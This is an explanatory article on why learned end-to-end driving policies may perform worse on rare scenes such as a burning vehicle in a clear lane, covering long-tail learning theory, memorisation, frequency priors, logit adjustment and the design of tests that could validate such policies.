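# How Learned Models Perform on Rare Situations, and What It Takes to Validate End-to-End Driving Policies for Them

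## Rare cases, training averages and end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving policy is a machine-learning model that takes in data from a car's sensors and outputs either a path to follow or steering and braking commands. Engineers train it as a single piece, mostly on recordings of people driving. Since most driving is uneventful, the training data contains a lot of lane-keeping and very few scenes that a driver would remember years later. Researchers in machine learning and in vehicle safety disagree about how much this matters and how to find out before the car is on the road.

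*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post by the robotaxi company Waymo, mentions a rare scene in which a vehicle is on fire on the road ahead, but the lanes are clear and the car could physically drive past. In almost every recording with a clear lane, the driver kept going, but here a sensible driver might turn around or take another route. Does a policy make larger errors in this scene than in ordinary traffic? When it errs, does it err toward the usual behaviour, in this case driving past the fire? What evidence on either question would be enough to justify letting the policy drive?

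Scenes of this kind are rare even in a very large fleet's records. To build *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of unusual driving scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for things like debris in the lane, cyclists losing control, flooded roads and roadside fires. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers rejected about 70% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in three thousand. That figure covers all kinds of unusual scenes, so burning vehicles alone must be far rarer.

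### Training on an average

Training a model means adjusting its internal parameters, written $\theta$, until its outputs fit the examples as well as possible on average. In the standard form that Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, give, the aim is to find

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i)$$

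For a driving policy, $x_i$ is the sensor data at some moment, $y_i$ is the path the human driver took, $f(x_i;\theta)$ is the path the model proposes, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two paths are. We can sort the $N$ examples into groups of similar cases (subpopulations). If group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data and has average loss $L_k(\theta)$, the quantity to minimise is $\sum_k p_k L_k(\theta)$, so each group counts in proportion to its share.

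If unusual scenes make up 0.03% of the training data, reducing the average loss on them by 1 lowers the overall average by 0.0003, about the same as reducing the loss on all other scenes by 0.0003. The trained model may still handle unusual scenes well, because a flexible enough model may fit both groups almost perfectly, and developers can show it the rare examples more often or give them extra weight. There are theoretical reasons to expect the model to do worse on unusual scenes, but how much worse it does in practice has to be measured.

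A long tail consists of many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the whole. Li and colleagues describe a dataset as long-tailed when the frequencies of its subpopulations follow something like Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common group is a tenth as frequent as the most common one and the thousandth is a thousandth as frequent. These groups need not match categories that a person would name. For driving, *Dash2Sim* (2026) lists rare objects (animals, debris), rare road layouts, rare behaviour by others and rare weather, and notes that these often occur together.

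The distribution of rare cases matters as well as their total frequency. The autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first world, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing will show each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers can fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing will reveal only 1% of them, and fixing all of those will reduce the rate only to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

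### Rare, out of distribution, extreme, hard

People use "rare" to mean at least four different things, and much of the argument about learned models and rare cases goes wrong because it confuses them.

A rare input belongs to a type that makes up a small share of the training data, but it can be familiar to drivers. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a collection of a thousand nine-second driving scenarios. Night driving counts as long-tail data there because 88% of the recordings come from daytime. Lane changes also count as long-tail data.

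An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data, such as snow for a policy that learned to drive in a city where it never snows. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes rare but valid cases, which come from a region of the data distribution with small but nonzero probability, from out-of-distribution cases, which come from a region with zero probability. The classification therefore depends on the dataset, so a burning car is out of distribution for a fleet that never recorded one but rare for a fleet that recorded three. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) similarly defines corner cases relative to the data collected so far, so a case stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training set.

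The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definition, because no two camera images are identical and what counts as "unlike anything" depends on how coarsely one groups them. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflections of red lights. Children, raincoats and red lights are all common in recorded driving, but perhaps nobody has ever recorded this combination.

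An extreme outcome is an unusual result that can follow an ordinary input. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the risk-assurance company DNV, describes one car following another. Nearly always this is uneventful, but at certain distances and speeds, a sudden stop by the car in front ends in a collision. Car-following is about the most common input a driving policy receives, and a moment before the brake lights come on, the policy has nothing unusual to recognise. An analyst who collects crashes and calls them rare cases has sorted the recordings by how they ended rather than by what the policy saw.

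In hard cases, the right action is difficult to determine however many examples the model has seen. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that at an unprotected turn, where the car must find its own gap in the traffic, it may reasonably wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues from others. These turns are hard even though city drivers make them every day. A cow standing in the lane at noon is rare in most cities, but the right action is clearly to stop.

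*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) classifies inputs by whether data covers them densely or thinly and whether their answers are clear or ambiguous. Inputs with thin coverage and ambiguous answers are difficult to handle. Suppose the logs hold a single example of a driver crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. The data alone cannot show whether that was the right decision or a mistake, so a developer who removes suspicious examples may delete exactly the rare ones the model needed.

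Datasets of "long-tail" driving tend to mix rarity, difficulty and danger on purpose. *nuReasoning* (2026) treats a clip as valuable long-tail data only if the unusual element changed how the car drove, and it gives top scores to scenes that are extremely rare and involve imminent collision risk or highly atypical hazards. To compare their dataset with others, Xu and colleagues had a language model give each scene a "rarity" score, with instructions that also covered complexity and risk. This mix makes sense for demanding test material, but if a policy does badly on such a set, its score alone can't show that rarity was the reason, since the scenes were also harder and more dangerous.

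The usual terms for rare situations have no settled definitions. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes one proposal in which an edge case has one extreme condition, such as very low visibility, while a corner case combines several ordinary conditions, such as moderate rain on a busy curve. It also finds that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) prefers "critical scenario", which is defined by a different property, the potential for harm.

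### One model, several modules, or both

Engineers traditionally split a self-driving system into modules. A perception module finds and labels objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path that a controller then carries out. Engineers can test each part separately and trace a failure to the part that caused it. But information about the scene is lost between modules. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a perception module typically passes on only a box around each object and a label. In the example of the burning vehicle, the planner might receive "vehicle, stationary" and nothing about the fire, unless someone had added a field for it.

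An end-to-end policy has no such hand-built bottleneck. In its original form, the model maps camera images straight to steering. ALVINN did this in 1989 with a small neural network that took in a 30-by-32-pixel road image and laser range readings. Guan and colleagues warn that the term "end-to-end" has since taken on several meanings. Many current systems still produce maps, object lists or forecasts on the way to a plan, but they count as end-to-end because developers train all these parts together toward the final driving decision. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Wayve, a British company, as training a single model for the entire driving task, and Tesla as having replaced an explicitly modular design with an end-to-end one.

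Hybrids keep the joint training and add explicit structure. Waymo trains its system end to end but also has it output objects and road elements in a form that other software can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the main model proposes for violations of physical limits and traffic law. It also argues that pure end-to-end systems risk failures that nobody can explain. Waymo is defending its own design, although its point about tracing failures is a common one. It is less clear that a checking layer solves the rare-case problem. A check confined to collisions and traffic law might well approve a path past the burning vehicle, because the lane is clear and driving in it is legal. In Waymo's account, the warning comes instead from a vision-language model within the system, trained to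 interpret unusual scenes.

### Learning and testing a policy

Developers train most end-to-end policies by imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, lets the model act, usually in simulation, and rewards it for good results. The recorded path is a convenient target for imitation, but it shows only what one driver did on one occasion, so another safe path through the same scene counts as an error.

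Imitation can also create rare cases on ordinary streets where nothing unusual is happening. If the policy drifts slightly off the path a human would have taken, it reaches positions that human drivers were seldom in. It has fewer training examples for those positions, so it may drift further.

Whether a test can detect this depends on its design. In open-loop testing, the tester feeds the policy recorded sensor data and compares its plan with what the driver did, for instance by the average distance between the two paths, but the plan is never carried out. In closed-loop testing, on a road or in a simulator, the policy actually drives, so its actions affect what it sees next. If the policy brakes late for the burning vehicle, an open-loop test records a difference of some metres and continues with the next recorded frame, in which the human driver braked in time. In a closed-loop test, the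 car is now closer to the fire, and the policy must plan from that position. Some tests fall in between, such as the benchmark NAVSIM, which uses real recordings to simulate the outcome of a plan but does not let the other traffic react.

Exposure is how often a vehicle meets a given kind of situation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines it as the expected number of encounters per unit of driving time, written $\mathbb{E}[n_C]$ for a scenario category $C$. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also allows exposure to be expressed as a share of driving time. The two measures can give very different numbers. For example, a car that meets one work zone every ten hours and takes six minutes to get through it has an encounter rate of 0.1 per hour but spends 1% of its time in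 work zones. Multiplying the encounter rate by the probability of failure per encounter gives the rate of failures on the road.

Exposure, meaning how often a car meets a situation on the road, is different from how often that situation appears in the training data. Exposure to flooded streets depends on the road network and the people on it, but the developer decides how many flooded streets go into the training set. If the developer adds many examples of a rare situation, any effect of its rarity in the training data should shrink, even though cars still meet it just as rarely.

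The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, a definition that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering standard SAE J3016. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle designed to operate only within a mapped area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle is safe within its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Narrowing the domain effectively removes some rare conditions, such as night or snow, but it does much less about burning vehicles, which a car can encounter even in daylight, in good weather and at low speed.

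### Two tests of "systematically worse"

Testing whether learned models do systematically worse on rare cases requires a comparison, and there are two reasonable ones.

One way to test whether rarity itself hurts performance is to compare rare cases with common cases of equal difficulty. Unless difficulty is matched, the test is nearly worthless, because rare driving scenes are often also dark, crowded or confusing. For the burning vehicle, a fair match might be an ordinary road closure at the same speed and sight distance that also requires the car to turn around. Guan and colleagues mention a benchmark, Fail2Drive, that uses paired shifts of this general kind. Measuring difficulty by the policy's own errors would be circular. Human performance is an obvious but imperfect substitute, since people may also struggle with a scene because they rarely meet it, and matching on human difficulty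 would then hide part of the effect of rarity. The cleanest option is to keep the test scenes fixed and retrain the model with more or fewer examples of such scenes, so that only their frequency changes.

The other test compares the policy with another driver, such as a human, a modular system or the previous version of the software, on the same rare cases. Because both drivers face identical scenes, the scenes don't need to be matched for difficulty. The result is closer to what a regulator needs to know, but it doesn't show whether the errors happened because the cases are rare.

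The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a policy fails in 1 of every 1,000 common encounters and 1 of every 100 equally difficult rare ones, while human drivers fail in 1 of 500 and 1 of 20. The policy fails ten times as often in rare encounters as in common ones, but only a fifth as often as humans in the rare ones. Someone could therefore truthfully cite these numbers either as proof of a rare-case problem or as a reason to deploy the policy.

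Both tests measure the size of errors but not their direction. A policy that slams on the brakes far short of the burning vehicle has made an error, but not one that resembles typical driving. To show that outputs move toward typical driving, a tester has to record what the policy did when it made an error and check whether drivers usually do the same when the lane is clear.

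## Why rare cases are learned worse in theory, and why predictions move toward common ones

In theory, a model should make more errors on rare kinds of scenes because it has few examples of each. Scarcity alone doesn't determine the direction of those errors, but several ordinary statistical rules shift predictions toward whatever was common in training. Some do so even in a model that has learned everything it can from its data. More data reduces the errors caused by having too few examples, but it may leave these shifts unchanged.

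### Loss share and sample count

A rare subpopulation with a share $p$ of $n$ training examples carries little weight in the average loss and supplies only about $np$ examples to learn from. These are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. A developer can make up for the low weight by reweighting the loss, but that doesn't add examples, such as another recording of a burning vehicle.

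Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, attribute poor performance on rare cases to their small weight in training. They describe a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a course of an antibiotic for acne, an extremely rare drug reaction. The hospital's early-warning model had learned mostly from lung failure due to sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and never raised an alert. In their account, if rare cases make up a share $\pi$ of the data, the gradient from those cases (the change to the parameters that would most reduce the loss on them) is at most $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times as large as the gradient from common cases.

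They give no proof of this bound, and it can't hold in general. Training settles where the weighted gradients of the two groups cancel:

$$(1-\pi)\, g_{\text{common}} + \pi\, g_{\text{rare}} = 0$$

At that point, the total gradients from the two groups are equal in size and opposite in direction. The gradient per rare case is therefore $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as large as the gradient per common case, or 999 times as large when $\pi$ is 0.001. The bound is a fair description of early training, when the model performs poorly on both groups.

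The low weight on rare cases does lasting harm when the model is too small to fit both rare and common cases, because it then learns a compromise that favours the common ones. Controlled experiments can test this by varying model size. If the model can fit both, the gradients from both groups shrink to zero and the weights stop mattering. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) makes the related point that reweighting the loss has little effect in such settings, because a solution with zero training loss still has zero loss under any other weights.

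The shortage of examples is harder to overcome. If a group's share is exactly $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, the training set has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it, a 37% chance of containing one, and a 26% chance of containing two or more. When a learner estimates an average from $k$ independent examples, its typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a group with 10 examples has about 32 times the error of a group with 10,000. This comparison is too pessimistic for driving if it treats each group as a separate learning problem, because a policy that can steer round a parked van has already learned a good part of what it needs for a fallen tree.

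### Cases that appear only once

The best-known theoretical result about rare cases is Feldman's (2019) argument, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, that when data has a long tail, a learner must fit unusual examples to get close to the best achievable accuracy. Classical advice was to avoid fitting them. Feldman was trying to explain why image classifiers often fit 95–100% of their training labels, including plainly wrong ones, while getting only 50–80% of new images right.

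His basic model has $N$ subpopulations, each with one correct label, and $n$ training examples. The learner may know the general shape of the frequency distribution but not how common each subpopulation is. For many subpopulations, it also cannot reliably guess the label without seeing an example.

Suppose a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training set. If its true frequency is around $1/n$, remembering its label improves the learner's accuracy on future data by about $1/n$, but if it is an outlier that will almost never recur, remembering it gains essentially nothing. The learner cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to remember all such examples to keep the useful ones.

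The theorem puts a price on not doing so. For a learning algorithm $A$,

$$\text{err}(A) \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \sum_{\ell \ge 1} \tau_\ell \, m_\ell(A), \qquad \tau_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\right]}$$

Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the expected error on new data, $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve, and $m_\ell(A)$ is the expected number of subpopulations that appear $\ell$ times in training and that the trained model mislabels. $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and the ratio $\tau_\ell$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared $\ell$ times in $n$ draws. Each mistake on a subpopulation adds that subpopulation's frequency to the error, and $\tau_\ell$ is the best available estimate of that frequency.

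Feldman works this out for $n = 50{,}000$ examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about $0.47/n$ to its error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on these examples is wrong 90% of the time, which adds about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

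Ignoring singletons adds substantial error only when many subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman also shows that it adds almost none when every subpopulation is either well represented or far rarer than $1/n$. Koopman's imaginary world with 100,000 kinds of surprise meets this second condition for a fleet with a billion miles of data, since each surprise the fleet records will almost never recur.

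Memorisation has an exact meaning here. For a training set $S$ containing an example $(x_i, y_i)$,

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

which is the chance that the trained model $h$ gives the recorded label, minus the chance that it would have done so had that example been missing. A high value means that the rest of the data didn't imply the label.

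Feldman's argument still holds when some labels are wrong. A learner should fit a singleton as long as its recorded label is more likely to be right than any alternative, though failing to fit it does less harm when the margin is small. In a well-populated subpopulation, the learner can detect a wrong label from the neighbouring examples, and fitting that label can do harm. The theory therefore supports keeping the lone recording of a driver crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree, provided that human drivers are usually right in such situations.

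Outside the basic model, remembering one example is useful only if it also changes the model's output on similar inputs, which Feldman calls coupling. He proves that this happens for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions and argues that deep networks probably behave similarly. But one example gives little evidence about which of its features matter. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, describe tasks in which any near-optimal learner must store most of the information in many singletons, including irrelevant details, because it can't yet tell which details are irrelevant. Their proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, a big simplification for images or language, as they acknowledge. Their result suggests that a driving policy that has seen one burning vehicle, a blue van on a wet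 road, may partly associate turning round with blue vans.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each training image, they compared how accurately it was classified by models trained on it and by models trained without it. The difference is the image's memorisation score, which was at least 0.3 for about 32% of the images. Removing all of these from the training set lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. For 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the test set, accuracy depended significantly on one particular training image.

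This supports the theory, but the gap between 3.4 and 2.6 points is modest, partly because the highly memorised images include useless mislabelled ones. The pairs of single training and test images are better evidence because the theory specifically predicts them. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per digit.

### What the theorem leaves open

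Feldman's theorem shows that a learner which neglects rare training examples has a higher overall error than necessary. It does not prove that models do worse on rare cases, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. A calculation in the same paper addresses that claim more directly. Feldman imagines two identically structured groups of data, each with 5,000 subpopulations, ten labels and Zipf frequencies. With 50,000 training examples from one group and 10,000 from the other, the best possible learner has an error of 1.8% on the larger group and 11.3% on the smaller one.

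The two groups are equally difficult by construction, so the sixfold difference in error is due to sample count alone. Restricting memorisation, as strong regularisation or privacy protection can do, raises the error by another 1.5 points on the larger group and 3.5 on the smaller. In another version, the group keeps its 50,000 examples but has 25,000 subpopulations, and the best possible error is 10.7%. Multiplying the variety by five raises the error about as much as cutting the data to a fifth, which suggests counting examples per kind of scene rather than per dataset.

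These percentages assume that a subpopulation's label is pure guesswork until the learner sees an example of it. What a model learns from one driving scene should partly carry over to others, making the real gap smaller. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) points out that Feldman proves no upper bound on error, so a learner can fit every training example and still do badly on new ones. His results also concern labels, while a driving policy produces a path that affects the situations it faces next.

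Bolatov and colleagues give a small model in which they can prove success. Their motivating example is film reviews, scored by the number of positive phrases minus the number of negative ones. Positive reviews cluster around $\mu$ and typical negative reviews around $-\mu$. A few negative reviews are full of sarcastic praise and cluster around $3\mu$, beyond the positive ones. Half of all reviews are negative, and a share $p$ of the negative reviews are typical.

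A linear classifier draws one boundary between the typical negative reviews and the positive ones, which leaves the sarcastic reviews on the wrong side. Its error can't fall much below $(1-p)/2$, however far apart the clusters are and however much data it gets. With $p = 0.9$, it is right about 95% of the time overall but wrong on nearly every sarcastic review. A classifier that allows for two clusters of negative reviews can bring its error close to zero.

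However, the successful classifier is designed for two negative clusters whose frequencies and arrangement are known in advance. Its estimate of $\mu$ from all the reviews also gives the position of the sarcastic ones, $3\mu$, so it learns about the rare cluster largely from common examples. In Feldman's worst case, by contrast, other subpopulations provide no information about a rare one. Driving is presumably somewhere between these two cases, but theory can't determine where.

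### The frequency prior

The linear classifier in this example mistakes sarcastic reviews for something common because its single boundary can't do better. Even an ideal model will often prefer the common reading of an ambiguous input, for a different reason. Suppose a camera shows an orange glow around a stationary van. It might be a fire, or it might be low sun shining through exhaust fumes. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the rare reading $r$ against the common reading $c$, given the image $x$:

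$$\frac{P(r \mid x)}{P(c \mid x)} = \frac{P(r)}{P(c)} \times \frac{P(x \mid r)}{P(x \mid c)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds that a glowing van is on fire, before considering the details of the image. The second is the strength of the evidence, or how much more likely this image is if there is a fire than if there isn't. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the image must be more than 1,000 times as likely with a fire as without one for fire to be the more probable explanation.

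If the prior odds of fire are 1 to 1,000 and the evidence in an image favours fire by 200 to 1, the odds become 1 to 5, and the probability of fire is one in six. A model that outputs "probably not a fire" for such images is right five times out of six, but it misses every real fire among them. All its errors on these images therefore mistake the rare case for the common one, even though the model has no flaw.

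The most probable reading is a poor basis for action when the two mistakes have very different costs. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of driving past a real fire and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of avoiding a harmless van, each compared with doing the right thing. Avoiding the van has the lower expected cost when $P(r \mid x)\, C_{\text{miss}} > P(c \mid x)\, C_{\text{false}}$. Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives

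$$\frac{P(x \mid r)}{P(x \mid c)} > \frac{P(c)}{P(r)} \times \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is $1{,}000/500 = 2$. Evidence that favours fire by a little over 2 to 1 is enough to justify acting, even though the probability of fire is only about 0.2%.

At the threshold, the car would avoid 500 harmless vans for every burning one, and $C_{\text{false}}$ has to include the effects on traffic behind a car that keeps stopping for no visible reason. A milder response, such as slowing down, does less harm if there's no fire, so it can be justified on weaker evidence. The rule also requires accurate small probabilities. A model that estimates the chance of fire at 0.1% when it is really 0.5% will make the wrong choice, and checking a probability that small takes a lot of data.

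Imitation training doesn't account for how dangerous each mistake would be, but the drivers being copied presumably did. If most of them slow down for a glowing van, slowing down is the common action for that input, and a policy that recognises the glow will learn it. The policy can fail to learn this if it doesn't distinguish glowing vans from ordinary parked ones, for which the common action is to drive on.

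### Logit adjustment

If the pull toward common labels comes from the prior odds, it should be possible to remove it, and for classifiers the correction is simple. A classifier gives each possible label $y$ a score $f_y(x)$, called a logit, and its estimated probability for the label is proportional to $e^{f_y(x)}$. Menon and colleagues start from the balanced error, which is the average of the labels' individual error rates, so a label with ten examples counts as much as one with ten thousand.

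The best choice is then the label with the highest $P(x \mid y)$, that is, the label under which the input is most likely. Because $P(x \mid y)$ is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$, the classifier can get there by subtracting the logarithm of each label's frequency from its logit and choosing

$$\arg\max_y \; \big[f_y(x) - \ln P(y)\big]$$

For the glowing van, this correction raises "fire" relative to "no fire" by $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. Evidence of 200 to 1 adds $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. Fire trails by 1.6 before the correction and leads by 5.3 after it.

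This is the cost rule with a particular cost ratio built in. Raising "fire" by 6.9 makes evidence of just over 1 to 1 sufficient, which would be right if a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For a ratio of 500, the correct shift is $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$, which restores the threshold of 2. The balanced error thus weights a miss in exact proportion to the event's rarity. Driving doesn't justify that weighting, since an escaped party balloon may be as rare as a burning van but is much less dangerous. Menon and colleagues mention that their method extends easily to unequal costs, but leave the details to later work.

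Developers can apply the shift to a finished model or build it into the training loss, where it trains the model to separate rare labels from common ones by a wider margin. With unlimited data, either version minimises the balanced error. Some rival methods lack this guarantee, including one that rescales the classifier's weights on the assumption that rare labels have smaller ones. Menon and colleagues found that this assumption held under one standard training algorithm (stochastic gradient descent with momentum) but failed under another (Adam).

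The same arithmetic can correct a model trained on data where rare events are too common. Suppose developers add enough fires to the training set to make the odds of fire 1 to 9, while on the road they remain 1 to 1,000. Without correction, the model will overestimate the chance of fire. Lowering the logit for fire by $\ln(1{,}000/9) \approx 4.7$ fixes this. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes the general method, which replaces the training frequencies with those expected in use. It also stresses that the correction is unbiased only if the model's original probabilities match the training data. In practice they often don't, so Menon and colleagues multiply the shift by an adjustable factor.

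According to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), the method also assumes that the examples of each label look the same in training as in use. This assumption is more troublesome for rare cases, because a handful of training images can't cover what a rare class may look like, and shifting the scores can't supply the missing variety. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) gives an idea of how much this matters. Its experiments used a version of the image collection CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many examples as the rarest, and combined a data-augmentation method with two kinds of correction.

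| Correction | Frequent classes | Middle classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing rare classes more often | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

Logit adjustment did much better than resampling on the rare classes, with little loss on the frequent ones, but a 36-point gap remained between rare and frequent classes. Applying both corrections narrowed the gap, mostly by making the frequent classes worse. Most of the gap left after logit adjustment probably comes from a shortage of examples rather than a leftover prior. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) also suggests this. It removes the prior more carefully, using the frequencies implied by the model's own outputs instead of the label frequencies in the data, but this added only 0.2 to 1.7 points to twelve existing results.

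In driving, these corrections face a more basic obstacle because they rely on knowing how often each kind of case occurs. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) warns that they tend to fail without those frequencies, and most driving logs have no label for "vehicle on fire, lane clear" that would let anyone count such cases. Li and colleagues also distinguish rare classes from atypical examples within a common class. The cow standing in the lane at noon is an atypical example of a common class, because "stop" is among the most common actions in any driving log, so a correction for rare actions won't help a policy that fails to stop for cows.

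### Averages over scenes that look alike

Paths are continuous quantities, and with them another effect comes in. Suppose that in scenes which look identical to the policy, 95% of drivers hold their lane and 5% move 2 m to the left to avoid a ladder on the road. If training penalises the squared distance between the predicted offset $a$ and the actual one, the expected loss is

$$0.95\,a^2 + 0.05\,(2-a)^2$$

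Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 0.1$. The policy moves 10 cm to the left, which no driver did and is too little to avoid a ladder. In general, the prediction that minimises squared error is the conditional mean, the average outcome given the input.

Penalising the absolute distance instead gives the median, which is 0 m here. Somebody did drive that path, but the ladder no longer affects the plan.

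This argument depends on the scenes looking identical to the policy. If the policy can tell whether there's a ladder, it averages over scenes with ladders separately, so it predicts 2 m for them and 0 m for all others, however rare ladders are. If it is unsure and gives the ladder a probability $q$, it predicts $2q$ metres. With prior odds of 1 to 19 and evidence favouring a ladder by 19 to 1, $q$ is one half and the car moves 1 m, perhaps just far enough to hit the end of the ladder. The rarity of ladders therefore affects the prediction by lowering $q$, and training with squared error makes the policy predict a distance between 0 and 2 m.

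A policy may fail to distinguish scenes with a ladder from scenes without one because its camera can't resolve the ladder at a distance where the driver could see it, or because it was trained on too few ladder scenes to learn that thin grey lines across the road matter. The output is the same 10 cm in both cases, but training on more ladder scenes fixes only the second problem.

Averaging can also fail when neither choice is rare. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean path goes straight into it. This is a reason to have the policy predict several possible paths, each with a probability. In the ladder example, it would predict "hold the lane" at 95% and "move 2 m" at 5%, rather than a useless path in between.

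The frequency prior would still be there. A planner that always takes the most probable path holds the lane every time and hits every ladder that the policy can't clearly identify. Offering a second path helps only if the planner also weighs how bad each mistake would be. If the probability of a ladder is 0.05 and hitting it is 500 times as bad as moving over unnecessarily, holding the lane has an expected loss of $0.05 \times 500 = 25$, against 0.95 for moving, so the car should move.

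A policy that outputs a limited number of paths may not include the rare one. Suppose it outputs two, and training penalises only the one closer to the path the driver took. Suppose also that drivers differ in speed, with half ending up 5 m ahead of the average position and half 5 m behind. The mean squared error is about 0.19 m² if both paths cover the speed differences, but 25 m² if one covers the ladder manoeuvre instead. Training will therefore produce a faster and a slower version of ordinary driving.

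### Shrinkage and sorting by outcome

The remaining effects come from noise. Suppose a quantity such as how hard the car ahead is braking varies around its average with variance 1, and a sensor measures it with an error of variance 0.25. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate under squared error is $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ times the reading, with both measured from the average. A reading of 5 above average should therefore give an estimate of 4 above average. This adjustment, called shrinkage, is correct because very high readings come disproportionately from moments when the error was positive.

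Shrinkage, the pull of an estimate toward the overall average, is stronger for rare groups. Suppose the correct offsets for different kinds of scene have variance 1, and individual drivers' offsets within each kind have variance 4. The best estimate for one kind of scene is then a weighted average of the mean of its own $k$ examples, with weight $k/(k+4)$, and the overall mean. The weight on its own examples is 0.2 for one example, 0.8 for sixteen and 0.99 for four hundred. A learner following this rule would pull its predictions for rare scenes most of the way toward typical driving.

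This differs from Feldman's model, where the learner takes every singleton at face value because one label determines the answer for a whole subpopulation, or at least makes one answer clearly the most likely. One driver's exact path round a fallen tree is weaker evidence about where the next car should go, though it may be good evidence that the next car shouldn't stay in its lane. So the same recording can justify memorising the manoeuvre while giving less weight to its exact path.

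Outcome selection produces similar numbers without any pull in the model. Let an outcome be the sum of a predictable signal with variance 1 and an unpredictable part with variance 0.25, and let the model predict the signal perfectly. Whenever it predicts 4, outcomes average 4, and the same goes for every other value. Now an analyst collects only the cases that turned out at 5. For normal distributions, the average signal among cases with outcome $y$ is

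$$\mathbb{E}[\text{signal} \mid \text{outcome} = y] = \frac{1}{1+0.25}\,y = 0.8\,y$$

so the predictions for these cases average 4. The ratio is the same in standard deviations: outcomes five standard deviations above the mean get predictions that average four. The analyst will report that the model underestimates extremes by a fifth, although no forecaster with the same information could have done better on average.

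Scoring models only on cases selected by their outcomes can favor a worse model. If a model multiplies the signal by 1.25, its predictions average exactly 5 on the selected cases, so it appears perfect. But when it predicts 5, outcomes average only 4, and its mean squared error over all cases is 0.3125, compared with 0.25 for a model that predicts the signal itself. The same problem arises when forecasts are evaluated on record-breaking weather or driving models on a collection of crashes.

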